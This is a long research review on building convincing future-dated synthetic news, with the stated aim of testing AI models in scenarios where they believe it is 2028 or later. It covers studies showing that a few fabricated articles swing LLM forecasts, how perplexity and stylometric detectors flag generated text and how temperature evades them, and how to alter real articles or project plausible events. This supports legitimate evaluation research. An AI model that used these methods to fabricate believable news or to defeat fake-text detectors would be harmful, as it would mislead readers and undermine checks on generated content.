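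Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, wrote the articles. The prompt contained the question, some background, the answer to support, and instructions to write a realistic news article of 350 to 500 words with concrete numbers and quotations from named officials or analysts. Each article was dated 1 to 20 days before the forecast and took one of eight editorial angles, such as a breaking report, a data explainer or a roundtable of experts. The prompt prohibited mentioning forecasting or claiming that the question had already resolved.

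The generator did not always follow these instructions. One article written to support the answer that Tether would become insolvent reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which nearly resolves the question. It also quoted "Jane Doe" of "XYZ Investment Bank", which are obvious placeholder names. Other articles gave a team's record for a season that had not started. Even so, five invented articles about Tether raised the forecast probability of insolvency from 15% to 95%, so obvious signs of fabrication don't necessarily stop a model from using an article.

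### Why the balanced articles are needed

The forecaster searches for articles, rates each one's relevance, summarises the best as bullet points, makes five forecasts and reports the median. Its answer can change even when nobody has added false news. When Lu and Zhang reran it, the forecast moved by 0.06 on average, and 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5. Reading more articles also raised forecasts, whatever the articles said, from an average of 0.20 when the search found nothing useful to 0.46 when it found three to five articles.

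Lu and Zhang had the generator write placebo articles, which cover the same topic but give equal weight to both answers. Five placebo articles raised 30% of the forecasts that started below 0.5 to above 0.5. Five articles supporting yes raised 74%, so about 44 percentage points of the effect came from the articles' content.

A single article supporting yes moved 56% of the forecasts that started below 0.5. Repeating the run moved 12%, and five placebo articles moved 30%. No test used a single placebo article, so the right amount to subtract from the 56% is unclear, but it is probably between those two figures, which would leave an effect of 26 to 44 percentage points.

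The placebo articles may not have been very neutral. The Tether article opens with subpoenas from two regulators and a history of missed reserve requirements, which is bad news for a company whose solvency is in question. If many of the others lean the same way, subtracting the placebo result understates the effect of the articles that take a side.

### What a changed forecast says about belief

A forecast can cross 0.5 even if the forecaster thinks the article is probably false. Suppose the forecast without the article is p, the forecaster gives the article a probability b of being true, and a true article would settle the question as yes. The new forecast should be

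b + (1 − b)p,

which passes 0.5 when b is greater than (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). If p is 0.4, b has to be only 17%. If p is 0.15, as in the Tether example, it has to be 41%. The average shift from one article was 0.13, which for a forecast of 0.4 corresponds to a b of about 22%. An evaluator who needs the target model to believe that it is 2028 can't treat a changed forecast as proof that it does.

The forecasters in this preprint were also poor. Always answering 15% would have given a lower average squared error than any of them achieved. A version told to treat single-source reports sceptically was no harder to sway, with 77% of its forecasts crossing after five articles. Lu and Zhang think this was because it kept fewer articles, so the invented ones were a larger share of what it read.

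Larger models also follow such articles. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed one invented article in the prompts of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Of the stock-market forecasts that had pointed the other way, 75% to 97% switched to match the article, depending on the model. When the forecasts were repeated without the article, 17% switched.

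### Relevance scores and publisher labels

The forecaster rated the generated articles 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, against 3.4 for the real ones. This gap is unsurprising because the generator, unlike the journalists, had seen the question. The rating prompt covers whether an article bears on the question but not whether it is true, so the score does not measure realism. A large gap could be a problem for an evaluator, because a search that returns one article answering the question exactly, among several loosely related ones, may look contrived.

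The search step may also favour generated text because it is more predictable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had a language model rewrite documents at different levels of randomness, keeping the meaning nearly the same. Search models tended to score the more predictable versions as more relevant. In a stricter analysis, the effect was statistically clear in 10 of 18 combinations of search model and dataset, and usually small. This effect may have helped Lu and Zhang's articles in the search, which returned 84% of them, but it doesn't explain the ratings a language model gave afterwards.

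In Zhang and Stadie's tests, simple search systems that kept only five passages retrieved the invented article in 2% to 15% of runs. An evaluator who plants an article should therefore check that the target model read it before interpreting the model's behaviour.

Publisher labels made almost no difference to the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's study. Five articles raised the average forecast by 0.215 when labeled as coming from a major news agency, 0.212 from an obscure site and 0.214 from an outlet common in the crawl. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where news comes from, but the labels may never have reached it, since it works from bullet-point summaries and none of the prompts they print has a field for the publisher.

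Models of this size respond to a source when the text names it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of contradictory claims about people, places and organisations from NeoQA. Eleven favoured claims attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals. The label may matter more for a large target model, since Khan and colleagues found outlet preferences mostly in larger models. Whatever the model's size, the outlet's name can only have an effect if it is in the text the model receives.

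### Articles that persuade a model but fail a statistical test

Lu and Zhang measured the articles' perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts their words less well. The median was 2.9 for the generated articles and 8.9 for real news. These medians correspond to average probabilities of about 34% and 11% per token.

They then set a perplexity threshold that wrongly removed 5% of the real articles and correctly removed all of the generated ones. The 100% detection rate overstates the filter's accuracy because Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the generated articles and did the scoring, but the rate was still 92% when a different model did the scoring. Some of the perplexity gap between real and generated articles may also come from differences in length. The real articles could be as short as 80 tokens, and short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context for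 its predictions.

The forecaster relied on the generated articles even though perplexity scores from the same underlying model had identified every one of them. A model calculates the probability of each token as it reads, but the forecasting task doesn't require it to use those probabilities to judge who wrote the text. People may also fail to distinguish generated text from human-written text, as participants did in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), even when the text came from 7B models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an article is statistically ordinary just because a model acted on it or a colleague found it convincing.

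### Sampling temperature

A generator assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. Temperature, T, changes those probabilities before the draw:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens).

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 65%, 28% and 7%. A temperature of 1.2 changes them to about 56%, 31% and 13%, so the least likely word appears almost twice as often as at 0.8.

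Lu and Zhang normally generated articles at a temperature of 0.8. At 1.2, the articles' median perplexity doubled to 5.8 and they became much harder to detect: the same perplexity threshold flagged only 31% of them. Five articles still moved the average forecast by 0.211, almost exactly as before, which is good evidence that an article's persuasiveness is separate from how easily it can be detected by perplexity.

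A higher temperature doesn't simply make text more human. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts at several temperatures, and ran Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector. The AUROC in the table is the chance that Binoculars ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one.

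| Temperature | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 |
| 1.0 | 38.1 | – |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 |
| 1.2 | 7,049 | 0.006 |
| Human text | 14.3 | – |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so 0.006 means that the detector ranks human and machine text in the wrong order almost every time, because the machine text is far more surprising than human writing. A second threshold for texts that are too surprising would catch nearly all of the machine text. A person would notice it too, since the output at these temperatures is often nonsense.

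Lu and Zhang's articles stayed readable at a temperature of 1.2, probably because the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which excluded the strangest choices. A temperature that suits one model and set-up may therefore ruin the text from another. The human texts in the two studies also have different perplexities, 14.3 and a median of 8.9, so a perplexity threshold from one study doesn't apply to the other. Evaluators need to compare synthetic articles with real ones scored by the same model.

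Other features of style may reveal that a text is machine-generated when its perplexity looks normal. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 14 features, the most important of which was variety of vocabulary. Its accuracy fell only modestly as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0. However, trained classifiers can lose accuracy when the news comes from a different collection. One that Dubois and colleagues trained on a mixture of settings was at least 95% accurate on all of them, but its average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the BBC articles in the test with other news.

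Better generators can also produce articles that are statistically similar to real news. Zhang and Stadie had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 230 articles about sports, politics and the economy, using real passages on each topic. The detector Binoculars scored 226 of them within the range of real news, but it ran on two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A detector built on newer models might have caught more.

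### Asking the model whether the news is real

Zhang and Stadie asked models whether news passages were real, which Lu and Zhang did not do with their articles. They used 195 sets of five passages, each set containing one invented passage and four real ones. All the news was too recent for the models to know about. They showed four models one passage at a time, gave the current date, and told them to judge the content and not the dates. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming equal numbers of invented and real items.

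| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged items that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 59% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 68% |

The models can distinguish invented news from real news quite well, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that they cannot. Every model flagged the invented passages far more often than the real ones. When told that exactly one of the five passages was invented, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But they call real news fake too often to be a useful filter, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected more real news than Gemini did.

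It isn't clear how the models recognized the invented articles. One clue may have been that many reported dramatic events, such as a surprise $2.5 billion fine for Disney, while much real financial news is routine. The models probably weren't detecting falsehood itself, because when Zhang and Stadie changed a single fact in real articles, three of the models flagged 35% of them, compared with 34% of unaltered articles.

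These doubts rarely appeared in the models' explanations of their forecasts. In the simplest set-up, a language model classified 95% of these explanations as relying on the invented event and only 6% as questioning whether it was real. The forecasting prompt prohibited refusing to give a numerical answer, so some explanations may have omitted doubts. But asking directly whether a passage is fabricated may also make a model more likely to answer yes, which would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An evaluator should therefore ask the direct question in a separate conversation from the task.

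## Building future news from scheduled events and measured trends

The invented articles that models flagged in Zhang and Stadie's test may have stood out because many reported dramatic events. An evaluator can instead build articles from scheduled events and measured trends. Calendars give the dates of elections, summits, data releases and sports finals, and past figures show roughly where a price or an interest rate is heading. The evaluator keeps the scheduled dates, projects the figures forward and invents only the outcomes of the events.

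### What to copy and what to invent

US law sets the next presidential election for 7 November 2028, and earlier elections show roughly how many people will vote. A story about that election needs the right date and a plausible turnout, but the writer can choose the result.

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to invent elections, tournaments, natural disasters, economic crises and other events for 2030 to 2035. They wanted to test how well models take in new knowledge, not whether models would believe the events. Language models filled in new details using the structure of real events from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept whatever was already known, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. The researchers then checked that tournament brackets were consistent, that each typhoon's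 wind speed matched its severity and that no two disasters struck the same place at once.

Building the dataset took about 350 hours, and the researchers edited about 35% of the people, places and other entities by hand. Their 2034 World Cup contains 47,748 facts, including some about players' spouses. But they estimate that only 20 to 50 facts per event have real consequences, so an evaluator who needs a few headlines can decide only those.

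A distinction from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to sort these facts. The researchers trained models to answer as if from an earlier date, and another model judged whether the answers used later knowledge. The judging model's instructions allowed an answer to say that an event was scheduled, planned or expected, if people knew that at the time, but not to report the event as having happened.

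For synthetic news, the scheduled facts have to be accurate, because the target model may have been trained on the same calendar. It can't have been trained on the outcomes, so those only have to be plausible. An article also can't report outcomes from after its own date. For example, a story dated 6 November 2028 can mention that voting takes place tomorrow, but not who won.

### A bank rate one year ahead

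A worked example needs a published series and a measure of how much it moves. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025, since revised with newer data) gives both. The Bank of England's rate was 3.75% on 20 August 2026. Over the previous four quarters, G7 policy rates moved by a median of 0.25 percentage points per quarter.

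A simple projection with an error band is

band = y + d × h ± 2s√h,

where y is the latest value, d is the trend per quarter, h is the number of quarters ahead and s is the typical size of an unexpected quarterly change. The error grows with the square root of h because some of the ups and downs cancel out. If s is a standard deviation and the changes follow a bell curve, the band should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

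For the Bank of England a year ahead, y is 3.75, h is 4 and s is 0.25. Soleimani assumes rates stay unchanged, so d is zero. The band is therefore 3.75 ± 1, or 2.75% to 4.75%. It is probably a little too narrow, since a median change is usually smaller than a standard deviation.

A script then draws a value from a bell curve centred on 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose it draws 3.46. The Bank normally moves in quarter points, so the evaluator rounds this to 3.5, takes the date of a meeting from the Bank's calendar and writes:

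> Bank of England holds rate at 3.5%

The draw gives only the level of the rate, so the evaluator also has to decide when the quarter-point cut happened and keep it in a record for the other stories. A value well outside the band gives a headline like this:

> Bank of England holds rate at 7%

The wording is as plain as before, but the figure looks like a misprint or the end of a crisis the reader missed, because the rate would have had to rise 3.25 points in a year. An article could explain that rise, but then every other story from the same month would have to mention expensive mortgages and struggling borrowers. A figure just outside the band, such as 5%, is easier to use because a paragraph about a jump in inflation would explain it.

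### Why a script should choose the figures

Soleimani's own system leaves more of this to a language model, which writes scenarios for stress tests. These tests estimate how much a bank or an investment portfolio would lose in bad economic conditions. The model gets the International Monetary Fund's 2027 projections for growth and inflation in a G7 country and, in half of the set-ups, up to 20 recent headlines. The system picks the headlines by sorting up to 50 into 20 groups by meaning and taking one from each, so one big story can't fill the list. The model then describes a severe but coherent scenario for the last quarter of 2027, with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates and a written explanation.

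Automatic checks reject a scenario if growth is above 10% or below −10%, inflation is above 20%, or the interest rate is outside −1% to 15%. They also reject certain contradictory combinations, and scenarios in which growth is less than half a point below the projection. A second check scores the explanation for substance and coherence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna produced 838 passing scenarios out of 840, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B produced 744.

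These pass rates are weak evidence of realism, as Soleimani acknowledges, because a check that rejects 0.2% of scenarios shows only that they are well formed and don't contradict themselves. Limits this wide would allow a Bank of England rate of 7%. The models also had to give both the level of each figure and its change from the projection. Comparing the two was more revealing, because Llama's stated changes contradicted its levels in 90% of scenarios. A script can make the same comparison for a synthetic article that reports a rate, the previous rate and the size of the cut.

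The severity of the scenarios came mostly from the prompt. The main set of prompts gave ranges for how far growth should fall short, and GPT-5.6-luna stayed close to them. Without those ranges, its recessions were 1.6 percentage points milder. The recent headlines affected the results only when the prompt left the size of the shock open. Soleimani concludes that language models are best used to write the narrative around figures that someone else has set, as in the bank rate example.

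### Stories set after the event

An earlier experiment let the model choose the outcome. In 2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested versions of ChatGPT whose training data stopped in September 2021. They asked for a scene in which a family watches the 2022 Academy Awards. The prompt listed the nominees and asked the model to end with the presenter announcing the winner. For comparison, they asked directly which nominee was most likely to win. They ran each prompt 100 times. These are GPT-4's correct answers:

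| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Pham and Cunningham take this as evidence that stories improve the model's forecasts, but much of the gap arises because GPT-4 often gave no definite answer to the direct question. For Best Actor, about three quarters of its direct answers named several people or nobody. Of the 26 that named one person, 19 named the winner, Will Smith.

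The table covers only five forecasts, since a hundred answers to the same question count as one forecast. The story prompt clearly favoured the right winner in four of the five. GPT-4's training data may also have included some news of the awards despite its stated cutoff. The researchers checked for this by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, all of which GPT-4 got wrong. That makes a general leak less likely, but the training data could still have included news of the Oscars without including those other results.

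For writing synthetic news, the accuracy matters less than getting GPT-4 to commit to a result, which the story prompt did. A generator that answers a request for future news with caveats may be more likely to write a scene in which a newsreader announces the news. But GPT-4 picked the same supporting actor all 100 times, so an evaluator who wants varied futures should have a script draw the winner at random and put the name in the prompt.

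The story format worked less well for economic figures. GPT-4 refused to predict inflation directly, but it gave monthly figures when asked for a speech by Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank. For October 2021, one month past its training cutoff, the middle 90% of its answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. Pham and Cunningham found its forecasts no more accurate one month ahead than eleven months ahead. An error band should be narrow for the first month and widen for later ones, so the spread of a model's answers is a poor substitute for one.

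### Facts predicted from a database

Forecasting software can also choose the events. Amalvy and Huang (2026) used it in *Beyond Known Facts* to build YAGO 2026, a set of invented facts for every day of that year, each with a short text in newspaper style. They wanted to test fact-extraction software without the risk that a model had already learned the facts in training.

They started from YAGO 4.5, a cleaned-up part of Wikidata that covers events up to 2023. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date, such as a player, "joins", a club and a day in July. A forecasting program called TLogic looks for patterns in these facts and turns them into rules. One rule might be that a person who becomes an organisation's leader later stops being its leader. The program gives each rule a confidence:

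confidence = times the whole rule held / times its conditions occurred.

If 200 people in the data became leaders and 60 of them later stepped down (invented figures), the confidence is 0.3.

For each new fact, the method draws a relation at random, favoring common relations, and picks four possible subjects. TLogic predicts possible objects for them. A filter removes impossible facts, such as a city supervising someone's doctorate, and the method keeps the remaining fact with the highest confidence. It adds each day's facts to the database before generating the next day's, so someone who joins a club in March can leave it in October.

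This produced 4,209 facts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a text for each one, plus 852 texts that each combine two to four facts. The texts cost $9.88 in total. TLogic isn't a very good forecaster. On held-out facts, its first ten suggestions included the right answer 43% of the time. Amalvy and Huang argue that this doesn't matter because the facts only have to be plausible, which is also true of synthetic news.

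The writing is less convincing. Amalvy and Huang checked 50 of the combined texts by hand and found 41 fully consistent. One text they print as a good example is dated Friday 2 January 2026 but reports in the past tense that footballers changed teams on 6, 7 and 10 January. It is also described as a midweek update, despite the Friday date. A script could catch the first mistake by comparing the date of every completed event with the article's date.

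Other texts keep wording from the database they came from. One says a player "started being a member of" a Belgian football club, but a journalist would write that he signed for the club. In the published collection *YAGO Temporal Knowledge Graph Extraction Datasets*, one text spells the US college sports body "Ncaa", as its database entry does. An evaluator could avoid such wording by rewriting the facts as a reporter's notes before giving them to the generator.

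The dataset also gives some evidence that a future date makes text harder for a model to process. Amalvy and Huang tested how accurately Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, extracted facts. Its score fell by 2 points out of 100 when they changed the dates on real events from 2022 to 2026, and rose by nearly 3 when they moved the invented events back to 2022. The effect disappeared in the longer texts, but it is another reason to test several dates.

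### How far ahead the method works

Projections become less accurate further into the future. By the formula above, the band for the Bank of England's rate four years ahead is 1.75% to 5.75%, twice as wide as the band for one year ahead. Few events are scheduled that far ahead, though World Cup hosts are known many years in advance.

Language models' predictions get worse too. Dai, Teehan and Ren built Daily Oracle, a set of forecasting questions generated from each day's news. Between 2020 and 2024, models' average accuracy fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Part of the fall occurred because the period began before the models' training cutoffs and ended after them, so they went from remembering events to predicting them. These were older models, and the exact figures won't apply to a current generator, but it will probably also guess worse about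 2029 than about next spring.

The target model also has trouble predicting future years, which may help the evaluator. The less it can predict about a year, the fewer grounds it has to reject a particular figure. But the date itself also looks stranger, which may raise other doubts.

Models can also fail to use facts they have been given. Zheng and colleagues put their invented events from the 2030s into the prompts of three small models. In the best-performing set-ups of this kind, the models correctly answered 91% of questions about a single fact but only 33% of questions about an event's consequences. They declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences. Zheng and colleagues did not test events from nearer dates for comparison, so it is unclear whether the distant dates caused these results.

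### A future without surprises

The main objection to this technique is that real news includes many events nobody expected. The Bank of England's rate rose from 0.25% after its December 2021 meeting to 3.5% a year later. That 3.25-point rise is the same size as the one in the 7% headline that looked like a misprint. The band in the example would have missed this rise by more than two points.

A set of stories can be suspicious even if each story is plausible. If an evaluator projects 100 independent figures with 95% bands, about five of the actual values should fall outside their bands. The chance that none do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. YAGO 2026 probably has this problem, because its method always keeps the most confident prediction. A target model that reads only a few headlines is unlikely to detect this, but one that can search a whole archive might.

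Drawing from the full bell curve, including values outside the band, helps, but real surprises are larger and more frequent than a bell curve predicts. A war or a banking crisis also affects energy prices, inflation, interest rates and elections at once. If a script draws each figure separately, the set may show a deep recession in the same month as record hiring.

Zheng and colleagues deal with this by linking causes to effects. For example, their invented Typhoon Kael causes floods in Okinawa in 2032. They also sample places and severity levels evenly so that a few don't dominate. Even sampling makes sense for a test of knowledge, but it would give a news archive far too many catastrophes, because mild storms are much more common than severe ones. In synthetic news, each severity level should occur about as often as it does in the historical record.

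Telling the generator about a shock may not be enough to get realistic figures. When Pham and Cunningham added Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting oil and gas embargo to the Powell prompt, GPT-4's inflation figures became lower and less accurate. GPT-4 is old and a current model would probably do better, but Soleimani's milder recessions suggest that even a recent model may understate a shock when nobody specifies its size. It is safer to have a script choose the shock from a list of historical ones, set its size, and calculate the affected figures before the generator writes anything.

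An evaluator can estimate how many surprises to include by testing projections against past data. They would project a set of data series from, say, January 2024, then count how many of the actual values a year later fell outside the projected ranges. If 12 of 100 did, about 12% of the values in the synthetic future should too. One year isn't enough, since some years have far fewer surprises than others.

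A language model is a poor forecaster for this rehearsal if its training data covers what happened. Ding and colleagues prompted models for the dates of events, with instructions to answer as of an earlier day. GPT-5.4 gave the true date 50% of the time when the earlier day was one day before the event, and 7% when it was a month before. "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. A statistical projection from data that ends in January 2024 avoids the problem altogether.

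This method can't produce kinds of events that have never happened before, because it draws on a list of past shocks such as wars, pandemics and bank failures. The evaluator has to invent unprecedented events, which are also the ones a target model is most likely to treat as doubtful, as Gemini 3 Pro did with some of the real news from 2026.

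## Altering real news: changed dates, names and claims

Altering a real article keeps most of the journalist's prose, whereas an evaluator who projects a story from calendars and trends needs a generator to write it. The original article also makes a good control because it matches the altered version in topic, length and style.

The best starting point is an article published after the target model's training cutoff, because the model may have been trained on an older article and could recognise it even if its date is changed.

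### One headline, five alterations

Suppose a local newspaper ran this headline on 9 June 2026 (the headline and the people in it are invented):

> Mayor Ellen Marsh wins council vote on £40m tram extension

The table shows five altered versions, from the smallest change in the story to the largest. All are redated to 14 March 2028.

| Change | New headline | What stays authentic | What can break |
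|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | Mayor Ellen Marsh wins council vote on £40m tram extension | Every word | Marsh's term may have ended, or the target may know about an earlier vote |
| Number | Mayor Ellen Marsh wins council vote on £65m tram extension | Style, length and all other facts | Sums elsewhere in the article no longer add up |
| Name | Mayor Daniel Frayne wins council vote on £40m tram extension | Style, length and the event | The target may know Frayne in another role, or the article may still call the mayor "she" |
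| Outcome | Mayor Ellen Marsh loses council vote on £40m tram extension | Style, length and subject | Supporters are still celebrating in the fifth paragraph |
| Added claim | Mayor Ellen Marsh wins council vote on £40m tram extension as driverless trams arrive | Everything except the addition | The new words are not the journalist's, and the target may have grounds to reject the claim |

The number of words changed is a poor guide to how many contradictions an edit creates. Replacing "wins" with "loses" changes one word and contradicts half the article. The new date changes no words in the headline, but it can conflict with every age, deadline and phrase like "next spring" in the text, and the other four versions have the same conflicts. Choosing the date carefully can prevent a few of these conflicts. Both dates here are Tuesdays, so "Tuesday's meeting" is still correct.

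Drawing the original articles at random also preserves the newspaper's mix of topics, although it is still the mix from 2026. Models tend to skew this mix when they generate the topics themselves.

### Changing only the date

A date can affect how a model uses a text even if nothing else in the text changes. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 129 search queries and, for each query, the 100 passages that a keyword search ranked highest. A language model first sorted the passages by relevance. The researchers then put a publication date in front of each passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each higher one got a date a year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage. The model then sorted the list again.

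With all seven models, the top ten passages became newer on average, by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B). One passage moved 95 places. Larger models were mostly less affected than smaller ones from the same developer. Sorting by date alone would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so even the largest average shift is modest.

Some of the shift may not reflect a preference for newer dates. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would have brought in newer ones. A random reshuffle would also have made the bottom of the list older and barely changed the middle, as the researchers found. The second sort started from a different order than the first, which could have moved passages by itself, and the paper reports no second sort without dates.

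A smaller test with four of the models is better evidence. Each model chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models switched to the passage dated 2025 in between 8.9% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 25.2% (Llama 3 8B) of cases. Some of these switches are probably noise, since Zahran and colleagues found that moving a prompt's date by one day changed 4.3% of results. Repeating the test with the dates swapped would have shown how many were noise.

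All four models came out in 2024, so the newer date was later than anything in their training data. On balance, the date seems to have made them favor a passage rather than discount it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing future news. But 2025 was only months away for these models, and a model can rate a passage as relevant without treating its date as real. The result also suggests that when a test mixes redated articles with older ones in search results, the target model may give the redated ones more weight just because they look new.

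### Changing a number or a name

Changing a number barely affects an article's style. When Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in real articles, models classified the altered articles as fake about as often as the originals. The main risk is that the figures no longer add up. If the tram article also says that the council will pay £10m and the government the remaining £30m, those figures have to change along with the total.

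Names are harder because they come with roles. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, replaced up to three people, places or organisations in real news articles, changing every mention of each. They then built a detector on RoBERTa, now an old language model, and trained it on 5,000 articles, half of them altered.

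The detector was 66% to 67% accurate when one name had changed and 79% to 84% accurate when up to three had, compared with 50% for guessing. In one set-up, it detected about 48% of the articles in which a single rare name had replaced the original. Given its overall accuracy, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of unaltered articles. The altered articles scored 93 to 95 out of 100 on a measure of closeness to human writing, however many names had changed.

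The researchers also tested whether replacement names that fit the article are harder to detect. Two of their methods picked names at random, which could put the country singer Jason Aldean into an article about someone else. The third used GPT-2 to generate a replacement from the text before the name. In a report on a company's fundraising, it replaced the investor Relay Ventures with Samsung, which fits alongside Cisco and Bosch. With one replacement, fitting names were about as easy to detect as random ones. With up to three, the detector was 79% accurate on the fitting names and 84% on the random ones, so fit seems to matter more when several names are replaced.

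Jawahar and colleagues also built a detector that looked up each name in a database of facts. The lookups improved accuracy by less than two percentage points at best, and the detector found at most 14% of the changed names. A current target model has much more information about who holds which job, but it has not been trained on thousands of altered articles, so these rates do not apply to it directly.

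In future news, a new name in an existing role can be plausible, since a city may well have a new mayor by 2028. The evaluator should choose a name that the target model doesn't associate with another job, then change the pronouns, party and biography to match. But NeoQA argues that new names alone don't make a new story, because a model can still recognise the plot.

There is little evidence on whether readers notice a single changed word in a headline. *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (2019) describes a large collection of real headlines in which editors replaced one noun, verb or name to make each headline funny. Judges rated how funny the results were, not whether they looked fake. In the title's example, replacing "Taxes" with "Hair" keeps the headline grammatical but turns it into a joke.

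### Reversing the outcome

Adding or removing the word "not" can reverse a reported outcome. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, automated this in *New York Times* articles. A script deleted some negations at random and added the same number elsewhere, using GPT-2 to find places where "not" or "no" would read naturally. A detector trained on such articles was 53% accurate with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and reached 65% with six or ten.

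Human readers did better, but the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. The readers caught 59% of the articles with two changes and wrongly flagged 9% of the real ones. Some of the articles they missed may have kept their original meaning, because the added negation changed the meaning only 60% of the time.

An altered claim can stop making sense with the rest of the article. In one example, the original article reported that Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for US education secretary, became a punch line for suggesting that some school officials should be allowed to carry guns to defend against grizzly bears. In the altered version, she suggests that they should *not* be allowed to, which leaves no reason for the joke. The detector relied on style, so it had little chance of catching this, but a current model might.

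An evaluator who changes the outcome therefore has to change everything in the article that depends on it. If Marsh loses the vote, the quotations, the reactions and the date when work begins all have to change. A generator can rewrite them, but then it has written much of the article, which removes the main advantage of starting from a real one. It may be easier to find a real report of a lost vote.

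Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking*, reversed the meaning of real headlines from a local newspaper, for example by changing "most expensive cities" to "least expensive cities". They showed 55 people 36 screens, each with two true headlines and one false one, and asked which was the most recent, without telling them that any were false. Participants spent less time looking at the false headlines. A simple model that combined the eye movements of 28 people ranked a false headline as more likely to be false than a true one about 69% of the time.

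This is weak evidence that readers notice a reversal. Every participant saw the same version of each headline, so the 36 the researchers chose to reverse may have been less interesting to begin with. Showing half the participants the original and half the reversed version would have ruled this out. The researchers also never asked participants whether the headlines were true.

### Adding a claim

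Adding a claim to a real story leaves the original text unchanged but requires writing new text. In another part of their study, Schuster and colleagues had a language model add a sentence to the end of a human-written article. A detector trained on such articles could tell them from fully human ones with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 71% when a model had written the added sentence in every article and the detector had to judge whether that sentence was true or false. These generators are old and current ones may leave fewer traces, but a clumsy addition is probably easier to spot than a changed number.

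The content of the claim matters too, because a model may be able to reject a false claim without knowing anything about the event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers chose 20 subjects from news after October 2023, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ends, and had the larger GPT-4o write 100 false claims of 7 to 25 words about each. For a fifth of the claims, the prompt gave only a short description of the event. The other prompts added information about persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear or authority, that the researchers had found in 214,646 fact-checked claims.

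The researchers then checked in two stages whether GPT-4o-mini had already learned the material. First, they asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it and which facts it could recall. It reported no reliable knowledge of eight events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. It reported reliable knowledge of the other 12 from before its cutoff, so the researchers left those out of the main experiment. Most of the 12 were recurring subjects such as climate change, COVID-19 and 5G, which a model can have learned about before its cutoff even if the article is more recent.

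In the second stage, the model judged each of the 800 false claims about the remaining eight events and stated the basis for its verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for 398 claims. The stated basis was general knowledge for 370, a familiar conspiracy pattern for 31, and recall of specific facts for one.

The share of claims with no basis depended heavily on the event. It was between 55% and 63% for the Olympics, the Baltimore bridge, Iran's missile attack on Israel and Project 2025, a conservative plan for restructuring the US government, but 17% for the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. Conspiracy theories about the forum had circulated long before the model's cutoff, so GPT-4o-mini could reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people without knowing what happened in Davos in 2024. There is less history of conspiracy theories about bridge collapses,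 so a claim about the cause of one is harder to rule out.

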